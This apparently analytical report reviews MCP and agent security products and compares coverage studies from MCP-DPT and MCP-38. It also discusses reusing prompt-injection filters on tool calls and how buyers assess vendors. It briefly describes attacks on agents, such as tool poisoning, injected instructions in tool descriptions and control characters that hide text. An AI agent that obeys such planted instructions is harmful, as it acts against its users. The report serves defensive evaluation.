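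In March 2026, SentinelOne launched Prompt AI Agent Security and described it as a "new" way to discover and control agents. SentinelOne's *Turn Blind Trust into Verified Control with Prompt Security for Agentic AI* lists four functions for the first phase: finding MCP servers, scoring their risk, blocking prompt injection in tool calls and blocking malicious servers. Prompt Security had announced much the same functions ten months earlier. SentinelOne may have improved them, but the product it relaunched was already designed for agents.

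### Two studies of claimed coverage

Two groups of researchers have compared what MCP security products are supposed to cover. *MCP-DPT*, by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, sorts 49 attacks into six layers, according to which part of the system should stop them first, and judges 13 defences against them. It counts an attack as covered if the defence is in a position to detect, block or limit it. The table gives the share of attacks covered in each layer for four of the products.

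| Layer | MCP-Scan | Prisma AIRS | Cisco MCP Scanner | Lasso MCP Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 11% | 33% | 11% | 22% |
| Host | 8% | 31% | 0% | 38% |
| Client | 9% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Server and tools | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Network connection (transport) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | 83% | 17% | 17% | 0% |

The products do different jobs. MCP-Scan is strongest on attacks that arrive with a new tool, and Lasso's gateway is strongest on those that pass through the host or the network. Prisma AIRS scores best at the model layer, where prompt filters work, and among servers and tools. Its 0% for the network layer is less serious than it looks because that layer has only four attacks, and one of them, traffic interception, is usually handled by encrypting connections.

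MCP-Scan's 83% means it addresses five of the six registry attacks, including tool poisoning. The percentages are not detection rates, because the researchers did not attack the products. In Zhao and colleagues' test, MCP-Scan missed at least six of the ten servers built to represent tool poisoning.

Some of the ratings are also hard to check. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe 12 of the 13 defences but not Prisma AIRS, so the basis for its scores is unclear. ToolHive, which helps companies install and manage MCP servers, gets 100% for the registry layer, but the paper's attack-by-attack list does not show it covering any of the six registry attacks.

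In *MCP-38*, Shen and colleagues compared five tools with their list of 38 threats. None of the five belongs to the seven vendors in the product table above.

| Tool | Threats covered, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI MCP Scanner | 4 |
| MCP-Scan | 4 |
| Akto MCP Proxy | 4 |
| Promptfoo MCP Proxy | 3 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 2 |

Shen and colleagues report that the tools together cover at most 18 threats, but the entries in their list include only ten distinct threats. They found no tool that covers indirect prompt injection. Like Rostamzadeh and colleagues, they judged the tools' stated capabilities and did not measure detection.

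Low coverage doesn't necessarily make a tool poor. The 38 threats include users approving requests without reading them, which a scanner can't prevent. The count also gives every threat equal weight, so a tool that stopped every poisoned description would score no higher than one that stopped a rare attack. Customers would learn more by checking whether a product covers the attacks their own agents face.

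The studies disagree about whether MCP-Scan works while an agent is running. Rostamzadeh and colleagues classify it only as a tool for checks before use, while Shen and colleagues say it also has a proxy that enforces rules at runtime. Its GitHub description in November 2025 supports Shen and colleagues, but its successor, Snyk Agent Scan, seems to have dropped the proxy, so tables of what each product covers can quickly go out of date.

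### The vendors' case for reusing a filter

Reusing a proven filter in a new place can be sound engineering. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness whether the text comes from a user or a web page, and a vendor that has collected attacks for years doesn't have to start again. Check Point's David Meister makes this argument for Lakera in ChannelE2E's *Check Point Acquires Lakera to Build Full AI Security Stack*, where he calls its technology "proven at scale" and says Check Point was building it into other products, starting with its web application firewall.

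Where a filter runs can matter more than which filter it is, because a classifier that could previously block only bad answers can also block bad actions if it checks tool calls. AWS points out that guardrails around a model don't check the arguments the model sends to a tool. Its solution is to run a guardrail just before the call and cancel the call if the guardrail detects a problem. Another check, after the call, can replace a harmful web page with a warning before the agent reads it.

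A reused filter also works better alongside other defences. Trail of Bits released a test version of a protective wrapper for MCP in July 2025. The wrapper, described in the company's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), uses an existing guardrail to scan tool descriptions for injected instructions. It also stores the descriptions a user has approved so that it can detect changes, and it can remove control characters that attackers use to hide text on the screen. Only the guardrail has to recognise malicious wording, so the other two defences may still stop an attack that fools it.

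A filter's record with chatbots is limited evidence of how it will perform on tool results, which weakens the vendors' claim that their filters are "proven". When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested Protect AI's 2024 classifier on tool results, it stopped most attacks but also kept agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. Vendors could answer this objection by publishing detection and false-positive rates for tool traffic as well as prompts.

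Some vendors also argue against reuse when it suits them. Check Point's white paper *Agentic AI Security* warns that AI security "cannot be bolted onto existing tools", although Check Point was adding Lakera to its existing firewall. CrowdStrike takes the opposite position, and one of its executives told MSSP Alert that customers would rather manage AI in the security software they already use than in a separate tool. That preference is a good reason to buy a bundle, but it doesn't affect how many attacks the bundled filter stops.

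### How buyers and analysts separate products from features

Presidio, a New York company that chooses and installs technology for other businesses, has to decide which AI security start-ups will last. Justin Tibbs, its vice president for cybersecurity, said his team asks whether a start-up solves a pressing problem and offers something its rivals don't, and looks for companies that could become broad platforms (Alspach, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*). These are sensible commercial tests, but a product could pass them without evidence that it stops attacks.

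The same article includes HiddenLayer, a specialist that sold prompt filters in 2023 and 2024. In March 2026 the company added tools for investigating agents' activity and detecting multi-step attacks. A filter company can evidently try to extend its product without being bought by a larger company, though HiddenLayer's announcement doesn't show how well the new tools work.

Forrester advised security chiefs in 2025 to ask how a vendor was integrating the company it had bought, which features were available immediately and whether they would cost extra. It thought these integrations should be faster than some others because the acquired companies were small and had few products. But the first release of Lakera's Agent Behavior Defense came more than eight months after the Lakera deal was announced. The advice still applies, since Lakera's main detector for tool calls is in beta and SentinelOne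 has described its agent product as a first phase.

Narrow products can also be discontinued. LLM Guard, an open-source prompt filter from Protect AI, is no longer under development, and the Agent Security Index lists 9 July 2026 as the date it was archived. KuppingerCole's Jonathan Care expects prompt-injection detection to survive mainly as a feature of larger products, which is consistent with what the vendors now sell.

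The Agent Security Index lists 102 tools and has a separate category for platforms that monitor agents as they run. However, it places the products of Check Point, SentinelOne, F5 and Lasso, and Pangea's AI Guard, under prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails. That category does not reflect the full range of the first four, whose entries also mention newer agent functions, while the entry for AI Guard mentions none. The index lists its own laboratory tests of all five as pending.
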